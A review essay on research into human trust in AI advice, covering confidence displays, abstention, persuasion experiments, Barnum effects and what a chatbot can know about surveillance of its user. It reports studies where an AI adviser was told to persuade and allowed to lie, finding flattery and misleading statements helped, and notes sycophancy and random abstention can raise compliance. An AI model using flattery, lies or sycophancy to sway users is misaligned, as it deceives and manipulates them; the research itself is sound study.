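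Numerical confidence scores seem to help less than their precision might suggest. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with AI answers, half of which were again wrong. Adding a single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or accuracy, though people became slightly less confident in their own answers. This is likely in part because the scores were the model's own estimates, which are often too high for wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues had a similar problem with the logic questions, where the AI often gave wrong answers very high probabilities. Students who saw those probabilities got 47.0% of the questions right, about the same as those who saw only the AI's answers.

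More detailed displays of uncertainty had unwanted effects. When Villavicencio and colleagues shaded individual words according to the model's uncertainty about them, agreement rose from 67.4% to 73.0%, with no sign that people had become better at spotting wrong answers. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each step in the reasoning left agreement unchanged, but people clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. In real conversations, a chatbot may also add emphasis or an exact-looking percentage without any basis for it.

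### When the AI declines to answer

A chatbot can also withhold an answer. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people's response to the advice they do get. They had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions with help from an AI. One group received advice every time. The other group was told that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful, and on two of the middle four decisions the AI showed "No advice available." The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received equally good advice.

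The effect of abstaining depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the most self-assured 30%, acceptance was 53.3% with the AI that sometimes abstained and 38.2% with the one that always advised. Among everyone else, acceptance was 68.1% with the AI that sometimes abstained and 73.4% with the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sometimes abstaining seems to have kept self-rated experts from tiring of the AI's advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. When the AI sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. Experts in this group also reported less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis this explained only about 2 points of the increase in acceptance.

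The abstentions were random, so they gave no information about how reliable the remaining advice was. The experts became more willing to go along with the AI, but the researchers detected no increase in their confidence in its recommendations. A developer could therefore make some users more compliant by having a chatbot occasionally withhold advice at random.

### The user's own confidence

The effect of a confident answer depends partly on how sure people already are. In Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle experiment, 27 master's students answered each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

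Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58. Odds are the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, so a rate of 81.8% means odds of about 4.5. Four extra points would lower those odds to about 0.51, or a 34% chance of switching, which is close to the rate the researchers observed. The precise figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from an unplanned analysis of 206 disagreements.

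*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also reports, from four experiments on persuasion, that the more confident people were at the start, the less often an adviser changed their minds. This resistance helps people only when they are right. Cohen's students solved 37% of the puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, so they often had good reason to defer to it.

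In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip. Participants could ask an AI for advice, and did so 81% of the time. People who were more confident in the AI were more likely to ask for advice and kept their plans closer to it, while people who were more confident in themselves were less likely to ask and followed the advice less closely.

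The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each piece of AI advice. People who requested advice wrote more complete plans overall, but included that step in 15% of them, compared with 30% for people who declined advice. This gap could reflect differences between the people who asked and those who didn't. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose who received advice. Seeing it made people more confident in both the AI and themselves.

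A machine's stated confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgement. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year, first alone, then alongside an AI that displayed its confidence, then alone again. The AI's confidence averaged 80%, and participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards that figure and stayed closer to it after the AI was gone. The AI's confidence matched its accuracy, which was also 80%. Participants were right only 64% of the time without its help, so anyone who ended up as confident as the AI was overconfident.

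*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI expressed high certainty than when it expressed low certainty. This difference in confidence would not show up in a count of how many people switched their answers.

Few people know what normal network traffic on their phone looks like, so a user with a vague worry is probably not confident enough to dispute a chatbot's claim about it. A user who is already convinced that something is wrong may be as hard to reassure as Cohen's most confident students were to correct. Both points are inferences from experiments on puzzles and plans, where people had less reason to be afraid.

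### Three replies about the same phone

Suppose again that a user thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is monitoring their phone, and has already taken the battery and the odd text messages into account. The chatbot might reply "you are being monitored", "you may be being monitored" or "I have no way to know". None of these replies adds evidence, so the user's estimate should stay at 5%.

If the user takes the first reply to mean a 95% chance and moves halfway towards it, they end up at 50%. If they take the second to mean 40% and do the same, they end up at 22.5%. The third gives them no probability to move towards. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a hedged claim can mislead the user less than a certain one and still leave them more than four times as suspicious as the evidence supports.

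In experiments, people rely more on answers that sound certain, and hedging can reduce their agreement. But researchers tested these effects on trivia and medical facts, so we can only infer that "you are being monitored" would have as much influence on someone worried about a former partner. Fear could make the effect larger or smaller.

"You may be being monitored" is an impersonal hedge, and *I'm Not Sure, But…* found a less certain effect for hedges of that kind. The statement is also nearly impossible to prove wrong, because "may" can describe a 1% chance as well as a 60% one. It could also make someone suspect monitoring who had never considered it. The hedging experiments could not detect this, because every participant began with a question the researchers had chosen.

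Researchers have tested "I have no way to know" least directly. The hedged responses in these experiments still included an answer, and Wolczynski's "No advice available." didn't explain why there was none. A statement that the chatbot cannot see the phone might leave a worried user's belief at 5%, or a convinced user's at 90%. It might also prompt some users to look elsewhere, since participants in *I'm Not Sure, But…* reported doing an internet search for 34% of the answers with first-person hedges and 23% of those without.

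Training models to give this reply reliably is a separate problem. Even when they do, the rest of the message may weaken its effect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that real conversations mix many cues that experimenters usually study one at a time, and cites research in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer. A chatbot could admit that it cannot inspect the phone, then add five paragraphs, with links, on how stalkers install spyware. No experiment described here shows which part of that message a frightened user would believe.

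## Why trust stays high when no one learns whether the advice was right

A confident wrong answer would do less damage if people trusted the chatbot less afterwards, but they first have to find out that it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments on how trust in an AI adviser changes when people find out its advice was wrong and when they don't. The researchers registered their predictions before analysing the data.

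### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). The questions were hard, and people got about half of them right, no better than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers gave the model an answer to defend for each question, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

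The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It defended the right answer in all four for some participants, in two for others, and in none for the rest. In every group, it agreed with the participant's own answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer.

| Final question | Right answers shown after each conversation | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
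|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment: participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third experiment: participant sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation. They followed the adviser with the perfect record much more often than the one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students went through the same procedure but never saw the answers, and the adviser's record made no difference to how often they followed it.

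Students in both experiments were easy to persuade because the final question was one they had felt least sure about. In the first experiment, their average confidence in it was 21%. The researchers estimated the rate of switching by chance as (1 − confidence) ÷ 2, or about 40% here. An adviser that students had just seen fail four times in a row still persuaded 61% of them, clearly more than chance. The students had noticed the failures. On a seven-point scale, they rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 and their willingness to follow its advice in a real situation at only 2.5.

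The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser. Jones and colleagues randomly decided which of 420 students would see the right answers as they went along. For the final question, they chose one that each student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and had the adviser argue for the wrong answer. The always-wrong adviser succeeded with 21% of the students who had seen the right answers, which was not reliably more than chance, and with 48% of those who had not. The always-right adviser did slightly worse than that, at 38%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

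Half the students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint that named one answer as correct, instead of having a conversation. Conversations persuaded students 42% of the time and hints 17%. Students who received feedback also followed hints more when earlier ones had been right (25%) than when they had been wrong (6%). So part of the effect of a good record may have nothing to do with rapport, and people may learn how far to rely on an adviser much as they do with a fuel gauge.

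### Trust that starts high

Most people deferred to the adviser from the start, though the researchers had expected them to be wary until it had proved itself. In the first experiment, where participants were shown the right answers, they deferred to the adviser that was right half the time in 77% of their first disagreements with it. By the fourth conversation, that had fallen to 54%. In the second experiment, where students never saw the answers, persuasion did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. Trust fell when people saw evidence of error, much as Dietvorst's participants lost faith in a statistical model after watching it make mistakes.

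Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems is lost rather than gained. The evidence that trust is lost is stronger than the evidence that it isn't gained. In the third experiment, an adviser that had always been right gave wrong advice. When feedback had confirmed the adviser's record, 67% of students abandoned a correct answer to follow it, compared with only 38% when feedback had not. Confirmation of past success seems to have made students trust the adviser somewhat more, and so made them more likely to be misled.

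Even without feedback, students rejected some of the adviser's false claims. When they disagreed with the adviser during the first four conversations of the third experiment, they came to accept its claim 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet in the final conversation they relied on the adviser as much as the other students did. The researchers suggest that students without feedback were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

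Participants were protected from false arguments only when they already knew something about the subject. In a pooled estimate from the four experiments, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if the participant began 90% confident. If the participant began 50% confident, the difference was about one point.

### Human advisers

The fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and adults recruited online, added human advisers. These were other participants who, like the AI, had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. Everyone who received advice saw the right answers after each conversation. Across all five conversations, they ended up giving the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time.

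A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In this comparison the advice itself differed, whereas Logg's experiments put different labels on identical advice. The AI's messages were about four times as long, and human advisers often had to defend an answer they couldn't explain. Even when arguing for the truth, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. A correct answer with a bad explanation may do little to improve an adviser's reputation. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those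 talking to the AI guessed correctly.

### Flattery and the effort of thinking

Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking its labels against human raters' labels on a sample. They then looked at which tactics were associated with success when the AI disagreed with someone.

Flattery, such as praising the person's reasoning, was the tactic most consistently associated with persuasion. The odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high when the AI's opening message contained flattery, even after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. Misleading statements were also associated with success, though raters often disagreed about what counted as misleading. Appeals to authority and phrases such as "I see why you'd think that, but" were associated with failure. The AI may have used these in response to resistance,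 in which case they didn't cause the failure.

The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they can't say that it changed minds. Flattery also wasn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive when it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

The first three experiments also included a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Giving in was most clearly linked to *need for cognition*, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored one standard deviation lower on it were about 4 percentage points more likely to give in. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not detectably less likely to do so. Perhaps knowing a little physics doesn't help someone who doesn't feel like working through the argument.

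### Why people did better in older experiments

Several earlier experiments found that people can judge an adviser without feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018), 46 people decided over 500 rounds which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others heard nothing. The more accurate advisers had more influence in both groups.

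People can manage this by noticing how often an adviser agrees with them. Suppose there are two possible answers, the person is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 71% of the time, as in the dot experiments, will agree with the 80% adviser on about 63% of rounds and with the 60% adviser on about 54%. The 20-point difference in accuracy becomes a difference of about 8 points in agreement, which a person might notice over hundreds of rounds. People can tell the advisers apart more easily by giving more weight to rounds on which they felt sure, and Pescetelli and Yeung argue that they do.

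But if *a* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the adviser's accuracy, so agreement carries no information. The students in the first three of Jones's experiments were roughly in this position, since they got about half the questions right. Confidence would not have helped them much, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The researchers also fixed the rate of agreement at two conversations in four, so good and bad advisers agreed with people equally often.

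Jones and colleagues offer three further explanations. A choice between two answers reveals less about how much an adviser knows than a number does. In Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, people guessed the dates of historical events, and an adviser who dated the signing of the American constitution to 1450 would have shown their ignorance. A chatbot can also explain away an implausible answer, whereas advisers in the earlier studies could give only a number or a short phrase. Finally, four conversations give people far fewer chances to judge an adviser than 500 rounds do.

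Whether people can pick the better adviser without feedback seems to depend on the number of rounds and their own skill at the task. In Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, people got to know two advisers and then chose between them. In a task with dots, after 60 practice rounds with each adviser, people without feedback chose the more accurate one 57% of the time. In a task with historical dates, which people found harder, and with only 15 practice rounds, those without feedback showed no reliable preference, while those with feedback chose the more accurate adviser 67% of the time.

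An adviser can also agree with someone often without being accurate, as some did in Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment. People without feedback gave higher trust ratings to the advisers that agreed with them, but not to the accurate ones. One adviser agreed slightly more often when the participant was wrong than when they were right, so its agreement should have made people less sure of their answer. Accuracy had some effect on how people used the advice, but less than agreement did. Jaquiery and Yeung had participants choose between an accurate adviser and one that stayed close to their own guesses. People picked the accurate one 83% of the time with feedback and about half the time without it, when some always chose one adviser and some always chose the other.

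The same habit affects reliance on software. In Lu and Yin (2021), *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, with help from a model that matched most people's confident predictions 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Those who learned nothing about the model's performance relied on it more the more often it had agreed with them. In another experiment, participants learned the model's overall accuracy partway through, and from then on they relied mostly on that figure rather than on how often the model had agreed with them.

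Jones's design prevented the adviser from gaining trust by agreeing more often, but an ordinary chatbot can do so. A sycophantic chatbot will pass the agreement test whether or not it is accurate, so the older experiments are less reassuring about chatbots than their main results suggest.

### How far the results reach

The evidence that feedback is necessary comes from students at one American university talking to GPT-4.5. The experiment with older adults and GPT-5 had no group without feedback, so it couldn't test this. Participants earned nothing extra for being right, and the researchers measured their beliefs right after each conversation, so the effects may have faded by the next day.

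The adviser also differed from most chatbots, which are right about most things and more inclined to agree. It argued for whatever it had to, and for some people it was wrong every time. The questions were puzzles in which few people had any emotional stake. Persuasion was much stronger than in comparable studies, which typically find shifts of 5 to 15 percentage points, so 89% is a poor estimate of how many users a typical chatbot would persuade. The comparison between groups is more useful because it shows that, with the same record of errors, the adviser lost influence only when people learned of those errors.

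### Which personal claims ever receive feedback

None of these experiments tested claims about people's own lives, so applying their results to such claims is an inference. A sensible first step is to consider how a user could find out that a chatbot had been wrong about them.

A user can learn that a machine's claim is wrong only if some fact contradicts it and the user comes across that fact. This often happens with small practical matters. If a chatbot blames a phone's short battery life on an old battery, the user can replace the battery and see whether the new one lasts longer. The result comes within days and has few other explanations.

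Feedback on bigger decisions comes late and is hard to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that financial, dietary and career advice may take a long time to prove right or wrong, and that a failed job application can have many causes. They add that some interpersonal questions never get a decisive answer. A user who is told that a friend secretly resents them can ask the friend, but would expect a denial whether or not the claim was true.

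Acting on a claim can also destroy the evidence against it. Lu and Yin give the example of a college that rejects an applicant and so never learns how that student would have done. Suppose a user has been getting odd text messages and hears that a former partner is tracking their phone. The user buys a new phone with a new number, and the messages stop. They might have been ordinary spam sent to the old number, or might have stopped anyway, but the user will probably think the warning was right.

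Warnings about surveillance are also much easier to confirm than to refute. A user who finds a tracking device under the car learns that the warning was true, but one who finds nothing learns less, because a search can miss a well-hidden device. If a competent examiner searches carefully and finds nothing, the user should still consider the warning less likely to be true, especially if the search would probably have found a real device. But few users will arrange such a search, and those who ask the same chatbot what an empty search means are not getting ground-truth feedback. As a result, users' trust in the chatbot will sometimes rise after a true warning but seldom fall after a false one.

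Meanwhile, the chatbot may regularly give correct answers about sums and recipes. In these experiments, 67% of students gave up a correct answer after advice from an adviser with a similarly good record, but they had seen it succeed on the same kind of puzzle. The experiments didn't test whether people who had checked an adviser's sums would believe it when it told them they were being followed, so we don't know how much of the trust would carry over.

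## Machine verdicts about a person's feelings, character and future

Psychologists have repeatedly given people invented accounts of their own character, emotions and prospects, and many people accepted them. This happened even though people can check many claims about themselves, including a machine's, without waiting for outside feedback, because nobody else feels their moods or remembers as much of their past.

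Accepting a machine's correction is sometimes reasonable. The trial protocol *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?* notes that people's reports of their sleep often differ from recordings of it, especially if they have insomnia. A device that records what someone can't observe deserves some weight. In most experiments with false feedback, however, the machine had no relevant information.

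### Statements that fit almost everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) described a trick he had played on his introductory psychology class. He gave 39 students a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, ambitions and similar topics, and a week later handed each a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a news-stand astrology book.

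The students accepted an average of 10.2 statements as true of themselves. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated both the sketch and the questionnaire that had supposedly produced it about 4.3 on average. Psychologists now use the term *Barnum effect*, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, for the tendency to accept vague, general statements as descriptions of one's particular personality.

Most of the statements were probably true. Of the 39 students, 38 agreed with "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." Their mistake was to treat the fit as a sign that the questionnaire worked. A statement that 38 in 39 people accept would fit about 97% of the time even if it came from an astrology book. If we assume that a working test always produces true statements, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.03, so a student's agreement was almost no evidence that the questionnaire worked. Only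 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, so agreement with that statement has a likelihood ratio of about 3.25 and is much better evidence.

The students' trust in the questionnaire barely depended on how well the sketch fitted them. The most critical student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but still rated the questionnaire 4.

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the experiments that followed and rejects the idea that people accept such statements simply because they are gullible. People accept many of the statements because the descriptions fit and there is no other description to compare them with. In one experiment, students rated generic feedback as more accurate than their real test results, but also as less specific to them. People can apparently notice that a description would suit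 anyone, at least when a researcher asks them directly.

In most of the relevant experiments, people rated a generic profile as more accurate when told it was written specifically for them. People also accepted favourable profiles more readily than unfavourable ones. Whether a computer or a person had supposedly scored the test made no significant difference. Two researchers expected a computer's prestige to make unfavourable feedback more acceptable, but found no such effect.

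Those computers printed fixed reports, but a chatbot can attach a general statement to something the user has just typed and revise it if the user objects. Fortune-tellers do something similar in "cold reading", when they adjust what they say to a client's reactions. If a user mentions an argument at work and the chatbot replies that they "notice things other people miss", the user may think it has understood them, although most people would probably believe the same compliment about themselves.

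### False heartbeats and stress readings

Feelings are a harder test than character, because people experience them directly. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that gave people signals about their bodies while provoking an emotion. In 17 of them, the signals were unrelated to the participant's real physical state.

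In an early example, the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students pictures of partly undressed women while playing recorded sounds that he falsely said were their own heartbeats. Men who heard the beat speed up reported more attraction than men who heard it slow down. Men who believed the same sounds were meaningless noise reported less attraction overall.

Five later experiments with similar pictures also found stronger attraction when the beat quickened than when it stayed steady. It is less clear that people were trusting the machine. If they were working out their feelings from its report, the sounds should not have affected people who thought them irrelevant. Some of the experiments found this, but in one with 36 men, those who believed they were hearing their own hearts did not differ significantly from those who didn't. In another, participants' real heart rates changed more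 when they heard a quickening beat, so the false signal may have partly caused the feeling it was supposed to measure.

Results for fear and anxiety are mixed. When 60 people who feared public speaking gave a speech while hearing false heartbeats, the speed of the beat made no significant difference to their anxiety. But in a later speech, those who had heard a quickening beat were more anxious than those who had heard a steady or slowing one. In another study, the speed of the beat had little effect by itself when 54 students walked towards the edge of a roof 20 metres up. A quickening beat made people more embarrassed when they watched recordings of their own speeches. Sun and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies as good quality.

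Brief tests may also miss effects that take time to develop. In *Somatosensory false feedback biases emotional ratings through interoceptive embodiment*, false bodily signals changed people's ratings of emotional intensity only gradually, over blocks of 20 seconds.

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) comes closer to modern devices that interpret their wearer's emotions. In a survey of 188 people, many expected such devices to measure their emotional experiences objectively. The researchers then showed 64 people data on the electrical activity of their skin, which varies with sweating. They described it to one group as a sign of being "alert and engaged" and to another as a sign of being "stressed", and gave a third group no interpretation.

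The interpretation significantly changed what people said they felt. Participants described ways of testing whether the system was right, but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. That belief was partly reasonable, since the sensor did detect something they couldn't. But sweating can accompany excitement as well as stress, and the researchers had chosen the label.

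People resist a machine's verdict more when they are sure what they feel. In a small field study, *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), smartwatch users who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves over the watch. Even so, they sometimes worried when the data suggested they were doing worse than they felt.

### Invented predictions about investing

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would believe invented predictions about their own behaviour. The 238 participants gave their date, hour and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a ten-round investment game, dividing an imaginary $10,000 among high-, medium- and low-risk investments. The researchers told them that astrology, personality analysis and AI would each use this information to predict how they would invest in future.

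The researchers had written the predictions beforehand. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Each person received the same prediction three times, once from each supposed source. The version attributed to AI began with the claim that the person's "clicks, likes, and digital whispers" had been turned into a map of their future choices.

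Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each prediction was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated validity rating for the AI prediction was 5.10 for a woman with a bachelor's degree who had received a favourable prediction. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while the personality test scored about the same as AI.

Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, whichever source they came from. Subtracting this from the baseline gives about 3.9, just below the midpoint of the scale. So the researchers' conclusion that people generally found the predictions convincing applies mainly to the favourable ones. In *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis based on the same 238 people, participants also found favourable predictions more personal, reliable and useful.

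Participants seem to have recognised themselves in the prediction more readily than they trusted the system behind it. They rated its reliability, which covered whether the source was trustworthy, 0.91 points lower than its validity, and rated how personal it was 0.23 points higher than its validity.

People who believed more strongly in the paranormal or had a more positive attitude to AI gave higher ratings. A person one standard deviation above average in paranormal belief rated the AI prediction's validity about 0.4 points higher, and the same difference in attitude to AI went with a rating about 0.35 points higher. Analytic thinking, which the researchers measured with reasoning puzzles and questions about enjoying mental effort, had no clear effect. More analytic people gave slightly higher validity ratings, though this could be chance. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people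 who enjoyed thinking were a little harder to persuade, but they had arguments to examine, whereas a bare prediction gives an analytic person much less to examine.

People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI one. Lee and colleagues interpret this as "rational superstition", meaning trust in AI that comes more from intuition than from critical evaluation. The design also allows a simpler explanation, because all three sources delivered the same verdict, and anyone who already thought of themselves as a rational investor had a reason to rate all three highly. The researchers adjusted for paranormal belief and other traits, but not for whether the verdict matched participants' existing view of themselves.

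This also makes the lower ratings for bad news harder to interpret. People may have rejected the unfavourable verdict because it was unwelcome, or because it contradicted what they knew about how they handle money. Dickson and Kelly describe the same difficulty in research on the Barnum effect, since making a statement less flattering usually changes how many people it is true of.

### Predictions of a person's next choice

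Questionnaire ratings cost participants no money. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people would give up money because an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. They adapted *Newcomb's problem*, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant can take two boxes or only the second. The first always contains $1. The second contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The AI has already made its prediction, so the participant's choice can't change the contents.

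Taking both boxes always pays $1 more than taking one. But someone who thinks the AI can foresee their choice may expect the second box to be full only if they leave the first. No AI actually predicted anything. In the comparison groups, a random device filled the second box. In a third experiment, participants imagined everyday decisions with a similar structure. In one decision, a company had already decided whether to offer them a job, based on a prediction of whether they would interview elsewhere, and they had to choose whether to turn down another interview.

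| Decision | Gave up the sure gain: random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes, first experiment (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% | – |
| Boxes, second experiment, no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% | – |
| Boxes, second experiment, after a chat with the AI or practice with the random device | 15.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Imagined everyday decisions (303 people) | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

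Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. The true figure is probably smaller, because some people in the comparison groups took one box even when a random device had filled the other. In the second experiment, with 601 participants, the AI label raised the share who took one box by 27 to 30 percentage points. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect, so the effect is not specific to machines.

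Taking one box isn't necessarily irrational, and philosophers still disagree about it. But people who treat their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted should do so only if they think it accurate enough. If it is right with probability *p* whichever choice they make, the average payments they should expect are

one box: 3 × *p*

both boxes: 1 + 3 × (1 − *p*)

The first is larger only when *p* is above two-thirds. Participants in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at 62% or 63% on average, too low to justify taking one box even by this reasoning. Those who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both did, so belief in its accuracy can't fully explain their choices. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how closely they tie what they do to what they expect themselves to do.

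A program might be able to predict such choices. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a simple rule would have predicted about 70% of choices in an older Newcomb experiment by the psychologists Shafir and Tversky. That rule used people's earlier answers, but in Naito and Shirado's second experiment, people who had not exchanged a word with the AI still thought it would beat chance.

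In a fourth experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always "predicted" that they would take both boxes, so the second box was always empty. Fewer people took only that box as the rounds went on, but 30.6% still did so in the last round and earned nothing. Those who switched to taking both boxes made the fixed prediction come true. Across all participants, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% without it learning anything about them.

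### Personal details

Chatbots can now bring up things that users told them weeks earlier, and a reply that mentions someone's sister or last job may seem better informed than a general one. Naito and Shirado designed the chat in their second experiment to create this impression. Over eight exchanges, a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 asked about the participant's last expensive purchase, with instructions to keep returning to it in questions about luck, control and regret. It then described the participant's personality and claimed to know what they would do next.

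People who went through the chat were no more likely to take one box than those who didn't, and they rated the AI's accuracy about the same (62.9% versus 62.1%). The label "AI" may already have had any effect that a show of insight would have had. Participants had also typed the details only a few minutes earlier, so they had little reason to be impressed when the chatbot repeated them. They might be more impressed by a detail from a conversation they had forgotten.

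Personalisation made only a modest difference in the UK trial of personal advice and in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues. The Barnum experiments suggest that people may respond to the belief that a message is meant for them, even when it contains no personal information.

Personal details can improve a chatbot's advice. If it knows about a user's allergy, it can suggest safer recipes. But personal details can also make a claim more specific without adding any evidence for it. If a user has mentioned a former partner called Daniel, a chatbot might say that Daniel is monitoring their phone, with no more evidence than it would have for saying that "someone" is.

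### From flattering verdicts to frightening ones

The investors in Lee's experiment believed bad news less than good news. If this applied to every unwelcome claim, people would be sceptical when a chatbot told them they were in danger. Belief in such claims therefore needs further explanation.

A threat may be a different kind of bad news, because "someone is monitoring your phone" criticises somebody other than the reader, unlike "you are an impulsive investor". The claim is even flattering to a user who already suspected it, because it means they were right. Lee's participants had no such suspicion to confirm. They did, however, rate predictions as more valid when they were more interested in their own investment behaviour, by 0.27 points for each step on a five-point scale. The difference between the least and most interested people would be about 1.1 points, nearly enough to cancel the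 penalty for bad news. Someone worried about who has access to their phone is also likely to be very interested in the answer.

A chatbot's list of warning signs can also seem personal while applying to many people, as Forer's sketch did. Many people could point to a phone battery that drains quickly, a few odd messages and an acquaintance who seems to know too much. A user who recognises all three may conclude that the chatbot understands their situation.

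The evidence on fear is indirect. In one study that Sun and colleagues reviewed, 48 women looked at pictures of people who had died violently, and found the pictures more unpleasant when they believed their own hearts were beating faster. Some smartwatch users worried about readings they had reason to doubt. Both results show that a false or doubtful signal can upset people, but neither shows that being upset makes them believe the next claim.

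Dickson and Kelly found that people accept unfavourable descriptions of themselves more readily from someone of high status. A user who regards a chatbot as an expert might likewise accept its warnings more readily, although the early experiments with computer-scored tests do not support this.

Finally, ignoring a real danger can do far more harm than responding to a false alarm. If a precaution means giving up *C* to prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. Suppose that checking a phone takes an hour, and that failing to discover real monitoring would do harm the user considers as bad as losing 100 hours. Checking is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, including the user's starting probability of 5% in the earlier example. This justifies the check but doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true. A user who changes their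 passwords after a chatbot's warning may still think the warning is probably wrong.

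## What a chatbot can know about whether its user is watched or threatened

Whether to believe a chatbot's warning depends on the information it had when it produced the warning. That information can come from training data, the current conversation, stored memories of earlier ones, files the user supplied, and connected tools such as web search or an email account.

### What each source could reveal

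*Training data* is the mass of text from which a model learned to write. It covers how stalkers install spyware, what tracking devices look like and which firms sell surveillance services, and it includes the names of many real people and companies. But developers collect it before they release the model, so it contains nothing about who might be watching a user this week unless somebody had already written about that user's case.

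The conversation can contain good evidence of a threat. If a user pastes in a message from a former partner who threatens to come to the house and hurt them, the chatbot can recognise the danger about as well as a friend could, although it can't tell who really sent the message. Surveillance is harder to recognise because it rarely leaves such clear evidence for the user to share.

*Stored memories* carry details from earlier conversations into later ones. Google made this automatic for its Gemini chatbot in August 2025, as Chow (2026) reports in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real*. A memory could reveal a pattern the user had missed, for example that the odd text messages began the week after a break-up. But storing a user's suspicion does not confirm it, and if the system also saves the chatbot's own guesses, they may later look like established facts.

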